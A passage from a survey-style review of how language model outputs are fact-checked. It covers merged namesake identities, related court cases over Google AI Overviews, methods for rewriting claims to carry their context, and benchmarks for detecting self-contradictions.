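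The automated system also misses the opposite error, in which a text presents one person as two. If a biography introduced Aagesen the engineer and then "another" Aagesen who designed footbridges, the claims would form two groups, and both could link to the engineer's page and pass. Chiang and Lee tried an assignment rule for groups that matched the same page. It hardly changed the results, so they dropped it to save time.

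These models all date from 2023 and are far less capable than current ones, so we can't use their scores to estimate how often a current system merges two people.

### Four ways to answer incompletely

Shared names also cause errors outside biographies. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tests models with short questions such as "Where was Michael Jordan educated?", each accompanied by documents about several people, places or things with the same name. A good answer names each of them and says what is true of each. The model receives all the relevant documents, so any failure comes from how it reads them rather than from the search.

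One question asks which state Judge Day was born in. The documents describe Charles Bernard Day, Edward William Day and William Louis Day, and the correct answers are Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island. Lee and colleagues distinguish complete answers from four types of incomplete answer. Their automatic classifier uses three numbers: $m$ is the number of correct answers in the documents, $p$ is the number the model gives with the distinguishing part of the name, and $q$ is the number it gives without it. The sample answers below are invented.

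| Type | Sample answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All three judges by full name, each with his state | $p = m$ |
| Partial | "Charles Bernard Day was born in Alabama." | $1 \le p < m$, $q = 0$ |
| Ambiguous | "Judge Day was born in Alabama." | $p = 0$, $q = 1$ |
| No answer | "I cannot tell from these documents." | $p = q = 0$ |
| Merged | "Judge Day was born in Alabama and Ohio." | Anything else |

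Lee and colleagues consider the merged answer the worst because it can mislead. The ranking of the other answers depends on the question. If almost everyone who types a name means the same person, an ambiguous answer about that person may serve users better than no answer.

Readers may notice that the answer about Judge Day is merged, since nobody is born in two states. Merged answers to other questions in the set would contain no such contradiction. If an answer listed two professions for Shahan, it would sound like one person with two jobs. The set also asks for the school colours of Marietta High School, and a school may well have several.

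The classifier matches words, so it checks whether the right states and full names occur in the answer but not whether they are correctly paired. It would count an answer that swapped two judges' birthplaces as complete. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and saw no such case when they read 600 outputs. Claim-by-claim checking has the reverse weakness. It would catch a swap, because "Charles Bernard Day was born in Ohio" is false, but it would pass the merged answer.

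Lee and colleagues generated the set largely by machine. They looked for pairs of Wikipedia passages about different namesakes that shared a run of four to nine words, because they expected such passages to cover similar topics. A language model then wrote a question that the two passages answer differently, and further steps collected answers for any remaining namesakes. The set has 36,098 questions with 2.9 answers each on average. In a sample of 100, they found wrong reference answers in 4%.

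With worked examples of the task in the prompt, GPT-4 gave a complete answer to 58% of the questions and Mistral-7B, a small open model, to 43%. The examples improved GPT-4's result by 20% and Mistral's by 10%, although examples had not helped with biographies. An incomplete answer does not always merge different people into one.

### When nobody has sorted the sources

D-FActScore relies on Wikipedia's editors to give each notable person a separate article, so that a program can check each group of claims against that person's page. The separation is imperfect, since 2% of the AmbigDocs questions that Lee and colleagues inspected involved a document that discussed several of the namesakes at once.

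The open web doesn't sort pages by person. Chiang and Lee describe a doctoral student in computer science who has no Wikipedia article. A checker might find a LinkedIn profile and several pages on Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, all under the student's name. Before it can verify anything, it has to decide which of these pages are about the same person. A link from the profile to the index would help, as would a personal homepage that links to both. Chiang and Lee think a language model with search tools could do this automatically. They expect difficulty when pages contain little information about the person, and they leave that problem to later research.

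Sorting pages by person takes extra work, but the more serious problem is that the writer of a merged biography failed at this same task. A checker built on a similar model may also group the two people's pages together, and it will then rate the merged biography as well supported.

The method also mishandles people who have no Wikipedia page, because the linking formula returns the best match among the people in the source, even if that match is poor. An accurate biography of an obscure Tove Aagesen would be linked to a famous person of the same name, and most of its claims would be marked unsupported. This could hardly happen in Chiang and Lee's experiment, where the models wrote from passages about people who had articles, but it would happen constantly in a system that checked answers about private individuals. SAFE and VeriScore get their evidence from web searches, so they would need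 a way to sort that evidence before adopting the method.

Citing sources doesn't help a claim-by-claim metric catch this error either. Citation recall, a common measure, is the share of sentences that their cited passages support. A biography of Dick Hanley could score 100% if every sentence correctly cited either the swimmer's article or the football man's. Chiang and Lee make this argument but couldn't show it in their data, since the models' citation recall only ranged from 55% to 73%. Citations are more useful to a human reader, who can open both links and see that the articles describe different men.

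### Court cases over AI Overviews

Complaints about AI Overviews, the model-written summaries above Google's search results, suggest that this kind of confusion continued after the models of 2023. They also show the damage it can do outside a benchmark.

In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac and confronted him with a Google AI Overview that falsely called him a sex offender. The First Nation later apologised to him publicly. According to Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google*, a Canadian Press report from May 2026, MacIsaac has said that the accusations came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. He sued Google for $1.5 million in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026, arguing that the feature was defectively designed and that Google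 knew or should have known it could return untrue information. In December 2025, Google Canada had said that its summaries change often and that it uses cases of misinterpreted web content to improve the system.

MacIsaac's suit against Google ended before any court tested or ruled on its claims, so his account of where the error came from remains an allegation. Ridder (2026), in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, reports that the notice ending the suit, filed on 29 July, gave no reason.

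If that account is right, a careful judge would reject the claim "Ashley MacIsaac was convicted" without looking at the rest of the text, because an article about a man who shares only his surname does not support it. But news articles usually give a full name once and then use the surname, so a judge that saw only a passage from the middle of one could easily accept the claim.

In a reasoned judgment of 28 May 2026 (LG München I, 2026), a regional court in Munich ruled for a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. When a user typed "Verlagshaus24", the name of the publisher's shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. Its first cited source was a law firm's warning about another company. That warning did not mention the publishers, and the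 court found that none of the linked pages connected them with the company.

*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) summarises the finding as confusion between the publishers and other, shady companies. Whether similar names caused the confusion is unclear, because the other company's name is blacked out in the published judgment. Some of the disputed statements may also have had a different origin, as Google pointed to complaints that the publishers' own customers had posted on review sites and forums about undelivered subscriptions and unjustified payment demands. The court prohibited most of the statements the publishers had listed but refused two of the prohibitions each had asked for.

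Google argued that it was only displaying other people's content and was therefore liable only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation. The court held that the Overview was Google's own statement, mainly because it contained claims that none of the linked pages made, and partly because the system evaluated and arranged the material in its own words. The court added that if Google were not responsible, the publishers might have nobody to sue, since the owners of those pages had never made the statement. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability very unusual. The court's reasoning also fits merged identities well, since every source can be accurate while the false statement exists only in the text that combines them.

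Google also said that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that the Overview made a complete statement and gave readers no reason to check it. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link.

The court thought that Google could have compared the Overview with the pages behind it, and noted that Google had not done so even after the publishers complained. The comparison should have caught the error in this case, because no page made the connection. It would not have stopped the Hanley biography, in which each claim has a page that supports it. It might also block many true statements. The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* cites an analysis for the *New York Times* which found that AI Overviews were accurate about 91% of the time, but that more than half of the correct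 answers lacked support in the cited sources.

By the time of the hearing, the Overviews for this search had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company "mentioned in a similar context". The new text distinguishes two firms that the old text had merged, and D-FActScore rewards this kind of distinction.

The Munich decision is an interim injunction, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Connor, writing for the broadcaster DW in June 2026, reported that it was not yet final and that Google would appeal. Another German court dismissed a surgeon's similar claim but, according to The Next Web, accepted that Google can be liable for the content of its Overviews. The law firm SKW Schwarz similarly concludes from the Munich judgment and a second German decision that when an AI output counts as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle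 liable as if it had written the text itself.

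## Rewriting claims so that they carry their context

Dick Hanley's biography got a perfect FActScore because the claim about his death was no longer linked to the swimmer it was supposed to describe. One natural view is that the splitter is at fault, and that cross-claim errors are ordinary false claims that more careful splitting would expose.

Splitters do introduce errors. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out that FActScore attributes every error to the model that wrote the text, although some may come from the splitter. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, describes how a splitter could turn a false date of birth into the true one, so that the text is scored as correct on a fact it got wrong. A better splitter would make fewer such mistakes, but the claim about Hanley's death passed even though the splitter copied it correctly. If careless splitting is the whole problem,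 such a claim should fail once it carries enough of its context.

### Making a claim stand alone

Decontextualisation, which lets a reader understand a claim without the text it came from, must also keep the meaning the claim had there. The term goes back to Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), in *Decontextualization*, who worked on whole sentences. Hanley's death can take at least three forms:

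| Version of the claim | Evidence in Wikipedia | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| He died in 1970. | The football figure's article gives this year | Supported |
| Dick Hanley died in 1970. | The football figure's article gives this year | Supported |
| Dick Hanley, the swimmer born in 1936, died in 1970. | No article supports this | Not supported |

The third version turns a cross-claim error into an ordinary one, which a judge can reject without seeing the rest of the biography. A judge would still need the rest of the biography to reject the second version, because both men have the name it uses.

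Some tools only replace pronouns with names. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) has a repair rule that finds claims whose subject is only a pronoun and inserts the missing name, so that "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921" becomes a claim about Albert Einstein. This works for Einstein because few people would think of another one. If a name is shared, the rewriter also has to add detail that tells the namesakes apart, and decide how much to add.

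### How much context is enough

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, set two conditions for a rewritten claim. The first, decontextuality, requires that the claim mean by itself what it meant in the text, which includes picking out the same person, place or event. The second, minimality, chooses among the rewrites that meet the first condition. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of those rewrites and $\mathcal{E}(m)$ is the set of documents that fully support a rewrite $m$, the best rewrite is

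$$m^* = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M}} |\mathcal{E}(m)|$$

A claim that meets both conditions is a "molecular fact", one size up from an atomic one.

The second condition is needed because the evidence has to confirm every detail that the rewriter adds. Suppose four documents say that Tove Aagesen, the invented engineer, designed the footbridge at Vejle. All four call her an engineer, but only one mentions that she grew up in Odense. All four support the claim "Tove Aagesen, the engineer, designed the footbridge at Vejle", but only one supports "Tove Aagesen, the engineer who grew up in Odense, designed the footbridge at Vejle". If the search misses that document, the second claim fails even though it is true. Gunjal and Durrett's example is Ann Jansson. A claim that gives only her name can be checked against evidence about the wrong woman, but few documents about the right one give her date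 of birth and her club, so they settle on "a Swedish footballer".

Gunjal and Durrett measured how often extra context does harm. They took 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers and rewrote them with two existing prompts, SAFE's and a looser one. Where a rewrite had picked up a second fact, a language model wrote an article that supported everything in the answer except that fact. Gunjal and Durrett then read the cases in which the judge accepted the original claim but rejected the rewrite. Needless context caused the rejection of 1.7% of all claims with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the looser one, or roughly one to four claims in a biography of 40. Real documents would probably cause fewer such failures, since these articles were designed to provoke them.

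The second experiment used 726 claims that Chiang and Lee's annotators had labelled, taken from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. The judge compared each claim with the pages of everyone with that name. For a supported claim, a verdict counted as correct only if it was based on the right person's page.

| Form of the claim | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, supported claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims | Average length in words |
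|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Rewritten, looser prompt | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| Rewritten, SAFE's prompt | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

Every kind of rewriting helped. Molecular facts helped most with unsupported claims, which matter most here, but the judge still accepted 61% of those claims in molecular form. The results for unsupported claims come from only about 116 claims, and the judge was a small model, so a current one might do much better. The looser prompt had the highest overall accuracy, but when Gunjal and Durrett read 25 claims from each method, they found 52% of the molecular ones both clear and free of needless detail, compared with 16% of the looser prompt's and 24% of SAFE's.

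The experiment also shows the trade-off between the two conditions. With molecular facts, errors where a true claim matched several namesakes' pages fell from 16.2% to 9.2% of all claims, but true claims that matched no page rose from 1.8% to 4.8%.

### Which part did the judge check?

A claim with added context contains several statements, so a verdict of "not supported" no longer shows which of them is unsupported. Wanner and colleagues illustrate this with a model-written biography of Quentin Tarantino that gives his birth year as 1902 and calls him one of the most influential directors of 1930s cinema. A splitter extracts "He was a director" from this, which is true. A rewriter turns that claim into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false, and the text loses credit for the true part. Rewriting sentences before splitting them instead gives the text credit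 twice for "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker", because the splitter extracts that claim from two separate sentences.

DnDScore uses a single prompt to produce pairs of claims, each with a short claim and a rewritten version of it. The judge then rules on the short claim, using the rewritten one as context. On the biographies by 12 language models, the average score was 35.9% when the judge saw only the short claims, 47.7% when it saw only the rewritten ones and 51.6% when it saw both.

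Adding context changed about 17% of the verdicts that the judge gave to the short claims alone. Nearly all of these changes (16.50% of claims) were from false to true, and only 0.48% of claims went from true to false. Context therefore mostly helped the judge recognize true claims that it couldn't interpret on their own, and rarely revealed a false one. In one exception, the judge accepted "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" until the context identified the sitcom as "The Matt Payne Show", in which he did not appear. Context may also have revealed few false claims because the judge saw only the Wikipedia page of each biography's subject, so it could not draw on evidence about a namesake, as it could with a larger source.

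Wanner and colleagues also had a person check 100 claims from long answers to questions on Reddit. In each case, the short and rewritten versions of the claim had received different verdicts. The annotator agreed with the verdict on the short claim in 16% of cases, with the verdict on the rewritten claim in 77% and with DnDScore in 76%. On this sample, DnDScore was no more accurate than checking the rewritten claim alone, but it has the advantage that its verdict applies to one known statement.

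That advantage becomes a weakness with merged identities. Suppose the judge has the articles on both Hanleys. The short claim, that he died in 1970, is true of one of them, but the rewritten claim, about the swimmer, is false. A judge that has to rule only on the short claim may well accept it and miss the error again. Wanner and colleagues describe this pattern as the one case in which DnDScore may introduce an error, and found it in about 3% of cases. They attribute it to a mistake in the added context. In a merged biography, however, the context is false because the biography is false, so a checker looking for merged identities should report when the verdicts on the short and rewritten claims disagree.

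### A rewriter can attach the wrong identity

An example from Wanner and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether a mistake came from the rewriter or the original text. Their system extracted the claim "He began his wrestling career" from a biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera. The rewritten version called him "Fuerza Guerrera, also known as Juan Conrado Aguilar Jáuregui", which is the name of a different wrestler. DnDScore accepted the short claim, and Wanner and colleagues count this as a success because the wrong name did not cause a true claim to be rejected. But their prompt instructed the model to take context only from the biography. If the model did so, the biography itself had confused the two wrestlers, and the score did not reflect that error.

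Gunjal and Durrett's rewriter has more freedom. GPT-4 Turbo first identifies the subject of the claim and judges from memory whether several people share that name. If so, it picks a kind of detail that would distinguish them, such as profession or year of birth. It then adds that detail to the claim, using the text as context. It adds a detail for Charles Osgood but not for Julius Robert Oppenheimer. If its memory doesn't include a second Tove Aagesen, it will probably add nothing, so the method is likely to be weakest for obscure people. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, also object that relying on memory can introduce false details and that the method makes the model choose an interpretation even when the text doesn't show which is right.

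A rewriter that uses only details from the text can still hide an error, because a merged biography contains details of two people. Suppose a biography treats two women named Tove Aagesen, an engineer and a swimmer, as one person. The rewriter could produce "Tove Aagesen, the engineer, won a swimming medal in 1948", which is false and fails the check, or "Tove Aagesen, the swimmer, won a swimming medal in 1948", which is true and passes. Both are faithful to the biography. The second is the more natural choice, since a swimming medal suggests a swimmer, but it corrects the error that the checker was supposed to find. A rewriter would do better to identify people by a fixed detail from the start of the text, such as the year of birth, and attach that detail to every claim about them.

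### Missing conditions and comparisons

Names are only part of the context that claims lose. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, had four annotators examine 451 claims that SAFE's splitter had taken from two language models' answers to 14 prompts by real users. They marked 12.68% of the claims as incomplete, meaning that a reader needed more of the answer to understand them correctly. The incomplete claims fell into these groups:

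| What is missing | Example | Share of incomplete claims |
|---|---|---|
| A condition | Gold could lose 20–50% of its price (the answer added: if demand for gold jewellery disappeared) | 51% |
| A clear reference | "They reduce emissions" | 38% |
| A term of comparison | "The Intel i7 4770k is an older processor" (older than what?) | 6% |
| Something else | | About 5% |

The "condition" category includes dates ("as of 2023") and sources ("according to" some agency) as well as "if" clauses. The percentages describe only about 57 incomplete claims, but they suggest that a rewriter that only clarifies names and pronouns would leave most incomplete claims unchanged, at least in explanatory answers. SAFE had already tried to replace vague references before the annotators saw the claims, which may have lowered the share of claims with unclear references.

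VeriFact starts from SAFE's claims and uses three language models to find incomplete ones. If any of the three flags a claim, a model rewrites it to add the missing context. Together the three models found 89% of the claims that people had marked as incomplete. They also flag many complete claims, but Liu and colleagues accept this because rewriting a complete claim does little harm.

In a test on other answers, 22.5% of VeriFact's claims were incomplete, compared with 41.7% to 70.4% for four earlier systems. The test used answers in which many of SAFE's claims were incomplete, so these rates are not typical. GPT-4o, one of VeriFact's three models, counted the incomplete claims with the same prompt that VeriFact uses to find them. The resulting bias in VeriFact's favor is probably modest, because a version of VeriFact without GPT-4o still had only 26.3% incomplete claims.

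Repairing incomplete claims by hand also changed the verdict on 24.9% of them. Supported claims became much rarer and contradicted ones much more common. In DnDScore, by contrast, added context mostly turned rejections into acceptances. The results probably differ because the claims were missing different kinds of information. A judge cannot confirm a claim about an unknown "he", so adding a name helps a true claim, while adding a condition or date gives the evidence more to contradict. The hand-repair result is the best support for blaming the splitter, since the errors were already in the text and appeared once the claims were complete.

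### Leaving out what readers cannot resolve

Metropolitansky and Larson built their system, Claimify, for cases where the text doesn't contain the missing context. It first removes unverifiable content, then looks for ambiguous words and sentence structures. It checks whether a group of readers, given the question and the surrounding sentences, would probably agree on one reading. If so, Claimify rewrites the sentence to make that reading explicit and splits it into claims. Otherwise, it drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

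In their example, a sentence credits AI with advances in "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B". This could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the text adds that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, most readers will choose the second reading. If it instead calls both companies "environmental pioneers", which fits either reading, Claimify leaves the sentence out. When Claimify adds context it has inferred, it can put those words in square brackets so that users can see what came from the system.

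Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. Claimify dropped 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences as unresolvable, depending on the underlying model. With GPT-4o, 99.0% of its claims followed from the text, about the same as for VeriScore and more than for SAFE (96.6%) or DnDScore's splitter (89.1%).

Metropolitansky and Larson also measured whether missing context mattered in practice. For each claim, they produced a second version with as much context as possible, searched the web for evidence on both and compared the verdicts. With Google Search, the outcome was satisfactory for 80.6% of Claimify's claims and for 78.2% to 78.4% of the other systems' claims. The advantage is small, and the rule about ambiguity doesn't seem to explain it. When they removed the stage that applies this rule and searched with Bing, the figure went from 80.5% to 80.9%, a difference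 that could be due to chance. The stage did help in another way, because without it the claims captured less of the verifiable content and included more of the unverifiable content.

In the same test, between 7% and 10% of claims had a less visible fault, depending on the system and search engine. Evidence supported both the short and full versions of these claims, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. Metropolitansky and Larson give a hypothetical case in which a text describes Stephen Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. The splitter shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", and the search finds a John Miller who designs buildings. The verdict is correct, but the evidence for it is about the wrong man, as in a merged biography.

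Claimify's rule would not catch a biography that merges two people. Readers of Hanley's life would all agree that "he" is the swimmer, so the text is false but not ambiguous. When readers can't tell which of two people a sentence means, Claimify drops the sentence, and the score doesn't reflect the confusion. This is sensible for a system that must not attribute claims to writers that they didn't make, but anyone using it to grade texts should also count the dropped sentences.

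### Context as separate qualifiers

TriQua attaches qualifiers to a simple fact, which tries to keep the context while still showing which part is wrong. In Jin Liu and colleagues' example, VeriScore treats "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments" as one claim, so a text with the wrong year would lose all credit for it. TriQua splits the sentence into three units, the population and one qualifier each for the year and the exclusion, so a wrong year leaves 2/3 of the credit.

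TriQua, run with five different models, scored 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.89 to 0.91 and differed from them by about 8 percentage points on average, compared with about 9 for VeriScore. However, the human scores came from FActScore's annotators, who counted supported atomic claims. A biography that merged two people could also have received a high human score, so agreement with these scores doesn't show that TriQua detects cross-claim errors. RefChecker, an older system that uses simple facts without qualifiers, ranked the biographies slightly better than TriQua with three of the five models.

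TriQua's design probably makes it worse than molecular facts at exposing merged identities. It uses qualifiers only for details that modify the fact itself, such as the year of a population figure, and turns general properties of a person into separate facts. Hanley's profession, year of birth and year of death would therefore be split up again, and each would have an article that supports it.

### Errors that complete claims still hide

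Rewriting a claim to carry its context works when the text contains a detail that makes the claim false and the splitter has cut that detail. This covers unclear references, missing conditions and many merged identities. Careless splitting is a much weaker explanation for errors involving links, order and conflicts.

Decontextualisation can even remove the link between two claims. Wanner and colleagues report that one of the four kinds of edit in Choi and colleagues' scheme is deleting discourse markers, the words that connect a sentence to the one before. If a biography says that Aagesen designed a footbridge and "therefore" joined the state railways, a rewriter has good reason to delete "therefore", because the word makes no sense in a standalone claim. The rewritten claim, "Tove Aagesen, the Danish engineer, joined the state railways in 1943", is complete and true, but it omits the biography's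 false claim that designing the footbridge led Aagesen to join.

Some newer splitters instead write the link out as a further claim. VeriFact does this for time and cause by looking for words in the answer, such as "making" or "due to", that none of its claims cover. This reduced the number of missing relations from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer, so well over half were still missing. Besides adding context, such a claim asserts a relation between two events, so it needs evidence about both.

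Dates help preserve the order of events only if the text gives them. Suppose the biography describes the footbridge first and the railway job "some years later", with no dates. A rewriter might add the correct dates from outside the text, 1951 for the footbridge and 1943 for the job. Both claims would then be true, and the list would no longer show that the biography got the order wrong. A rewriter that used only the text would have to include "some years after designing the footbridge" in the claim about the job, which few prompts ask for.

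Conflicting claims may have no missing context to restore. The claims that Aagesen was in Canada for all of 1946 and that Aagesen was in Odense that summer already include a person, a place and a time, so a perfect splitter would leave both unchanged.

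## Texts that contradict themselves

A checker needs only to compare the two claims, without any knowledge source, to see that Aagesen cannot have spent all of 1946 in Canada and inspected a viaduct in Odense that summer. But in practice, both people and models miss many contradictions and see some that aren't there.

### What counts as a contradiction

*CONTRADOC* (Li, Raheja and Kumar, 2023) defines a self-contradictory text as one that contains ideas or statements that inherently conflict. Two statements conflict in this way only if they concern the same thing at the same time, use words in the same sense, and both come from the author. Long texts contain many pairs of statements that look contradictory but fail one of these conditions.

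An apparent contradiction may reflect a change in someone's views. A biography may say in chapter two that Aagesen distrusted prestressed concrete and in chapter six that she was an early champion of it. Both can be true if she changed her mind. But it is hard to tell whether she did, because an early champion would have had little time to distrust the material first, and the biography gives no date for the change.

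Two figures in a text can differ because they cover different things. If a guidebook gives the length of the footbridge at Vejle as 84 metres on one page and 62 on another, the larger figure may include the ramps or a later extension. Unless the guidebook explains what each figure covers, a reader can't tell from the text alone whether one of them is wrong.

An author can also report that sources disagree. "The parish register has Aagesen born in 1919, her gravestone in 1921" is consistent, because the author asserts only what each source gives. But suppose the author writes later in the same biography that Aagesen joined the railways in 1943 at the age of 24 and died in 1978 at 57. The first age fits only the register's date, and the second fits only the gravestone's. The author has treated both dates as fact, so the biography contradicts itself, though readers have to do some arithmetic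 to notice.

Other contradictions depend on background knowledge. One of Li, Raheja and Kumar's examples is a married couple later described as brother and sister.

### When the knowledge source supports both statements

A perfect knowledge source would expose the false claim in a self-contradiction, but real sources also contradict themselves. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. According to Wikipedia, François de Bourbon-Montpensier, who was born in 1492, received the title of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia dates the title's creation to 1492. A text that gave 1515 in one paragraph and 1492 in another could therefore score 2/2, because a checker normally stops once it finds a passage that supports the claim.

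Semnani and colleagues built a system called CLAIRE to estimate how common such cases are. It takes one atomic claim from Wikipedia and looks for anything elsewhere in Wikipedia that contradicts it. A language model searches, reads the passages it finds and uses them to decide what to search for next. It can also gather details to distinguish people or things that share a name, or ask for an explanation of a technical term. It then scores the claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent, and a person reviews the evidence.

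CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 claims drawn at random from a 2024 copy of English Wikipedia, and people confirmed 23 of those 44 as contradictions. The confirmed contradictions make up 3.3% of the sample, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. Semnani and colleagues call this rate a lower bound because CLAIRE may have missed some contradictions. Subtracting the margin of error gives a more cautious minimum of 1.6%.

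But their definition of an inconsistency is fairly broad, which raises the count. They used CLAIRE to collect 331 inconsistent claims for a benchmark, and 10.6% of these conflicted with another passage only because the two defined a term differently, which a stricter reader would call a difference of scope. More than half of the 331 were conflicts between numbers, and in 42% of those the numbers differed by only one, often in a date.

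The same analysis found that Wikipedia also contradicted 7.3% of the claims labeled as supported in FEVEROUS, a collection of claims for testing fact-checkers. The verdict on those claims depends on which article the checker finds. This violates FActScore's assumption that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict.

None of these figures measures how often a model-written text contains both sides of such a conflict. The risk is probably highest when a model writes from several retrieved documents, as with He and colleagues' incident reports. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, single out fast-changing areas such as news. A checker could reduce the risk by searching for evidence against each claim even after finding support, but it can never guarantee that its search was complete.

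### Finding planted contradictions

To test whether a model can find a contradiction, researchers need texts in which they know where it is. Li, Raheja and Kumar built their dataset, ContraDoc, from news articles, Wikipedia articles and stories of up to 2,200 tokens (very roughly 1,600 words). GPT-4 picked statements in each document and wrote contradictory versions of them. A program then either inserted one of these versions or replaced the original statement with it, and kept the result only if it still read fluently. Two annotators checked each document. The dataset has 449 documents with a planted contradiction and 442 without.

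The models of 2023 were bad at finding contradictions. GPT-4 found 8% of the contradictory documents when Li, Raheja and Kumar asked for only a yes or no, and 39% when it also had to quote the evidence. In nearly all of that 39%, it quoted the planted sentence. When told that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences, it included the planted one 70% of the time.

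Greater distance between the conflicting statements did not make the task harder. GPT-4's five sentences included the planted one in 89% of documents where the statements were more than four sentences apart, but in only 51% where both were in the same sentence. Li, Raheja and Kumar suspect that the type of contradiction explains this. GPT-4 found most conflicts over numbers (88%) and plain negations (85%), but only half of those over emotions, such as when a rescue team is described as searching for a boy first worriedly and then happily.

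People who checked 150 of the documents did no better. They flagged 36% of the contradictory ones and quoted the planted sentence in about a quarter. Li, Raheja and Kumar suggest that readers lose track of details in a long document. Checking is much easier when the two sentences are already marked, as they were for the annotators who verified the dataset.

Two later studies also used ContraDoc. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, compared several ways of prompting GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol and five "decision models", which choose between fixed verdicts and return a probability instead of writing text.

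| Detector | Contradictory documents flagged | Consistent documents flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People (150 documents) | 36% | 13% |
| GPT-4, asked to quote evidence | 39% | about 6% |
| GPT-4o, asked once | 76% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, majority of several answers | 79% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, told to review its own answer | 67% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Luna (decision model) | 44% | 8% |
| Perplexity Decider (decision model) | 55% | 5% |

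GPT-6 Sol hardly improves on GPT-4o with a second look, which is surprising given how much models have advanced in other areas. The comparison isn't exact, because the prompts differed and GPT-6 Sol had to answer without an explanation.

The dataset may also limit the scores. Perplexity Decider caught 91% of the contradictions made by inserting a sentence but only 32% of those made by replacing one. Inserting a sentence leaves the statement it contradicts in the document, but replacing that statement removes it. The document then contradicts itself only if the new sentence conflicts with something else, and that conflict is often less obvious. Real mistakes probably resemble the replacements more, since few writers state a fact and then its exact opposite.

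Planted errors may differ from real ones in other ways too. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review research papers, includes an audit of 50 contradictions written by a language model. Only 8% sounded obviously machine-written, but the paper cautions that synthetic contradictions may not resemble genuine mistakes.

The false alarms matter more in use than the table suggests, because half of the ContraDoc documents contain a contradiction. If only one document in 20 did, GPT-6 Sol would correctly flag about 35 of every 1,000 documents and wrongly flag about 124, so nearly four in five of its warnings would be false. Its stated confidence would not help much to identify the false ones, because it was at least 90% for 69% of the model's mistakes across all five kinds of error that Liu, Xue and colleagues tested.

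A model can also correctly flag a document as contradictory but quote the wrong sentence. When asked once, GPT-4o did not quote the planted sentence in three out of ten of the contradictory documents it flagged. To improve this, Tan and colleagues deleted the sentences it had quoted and asked again, until it found nothing more. The share of contradictory documents in which it quoted the planted sentence rose from 54% to 63%, but it now quoted more than six sentences per document. Filtering the quotations at the end reduced them to about two per document and lowered the share to 57%.

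### How often models contradict themselves

Mündler and colleagues reported in 2023 that 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences involved a self-contradiction. They prompted the model for the second sentence of each pair, so a reader of one finished answer would have seen far fewer contradictions.

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions within finished texts. Their benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts that ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a plot idea, while others supply an opening, an outline, or a beginning and an ending. A language model, o4-mini, checks the stories by extracting passages that might conflict, comparing them in pairs, and recording the quotations and its reasoning for each contradiction.

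The checker looks for 19 types of error in five groups:

- **Timeline and plot:** conflicting dates, a journey that takes two different lengths of time, or a character in two places at once.
- **Characters:** someone who forgets a friend or loses a skill without explanation.
- **Setting:** a town that moves, or magic that breaks its own rules.
- **Factual detail:** eyes that change colour, a captain whose surname changes, or numbers that don't add up.
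- **Narration and style:** unexplained switches between "I" and "she", or sudden changes of tone.

In one of the stories, a box of books is labeled "Donations – 1983", but a character later recalls that she was in middle school, in the late 1970s, when her grandmother gave the books away.

Not all 19 types are self-contradictions in the sense used here. A dropped plot thread is an omission, and a shift in style doesn't make any claim false. One published example, a lady in Victorian London who takes out an iPhone, conflicts with history more than with the rest of the story. Still, errors of factual detail and timeline were the most common overall.

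| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average story length in words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.537 | 6,237 | 0.27 |
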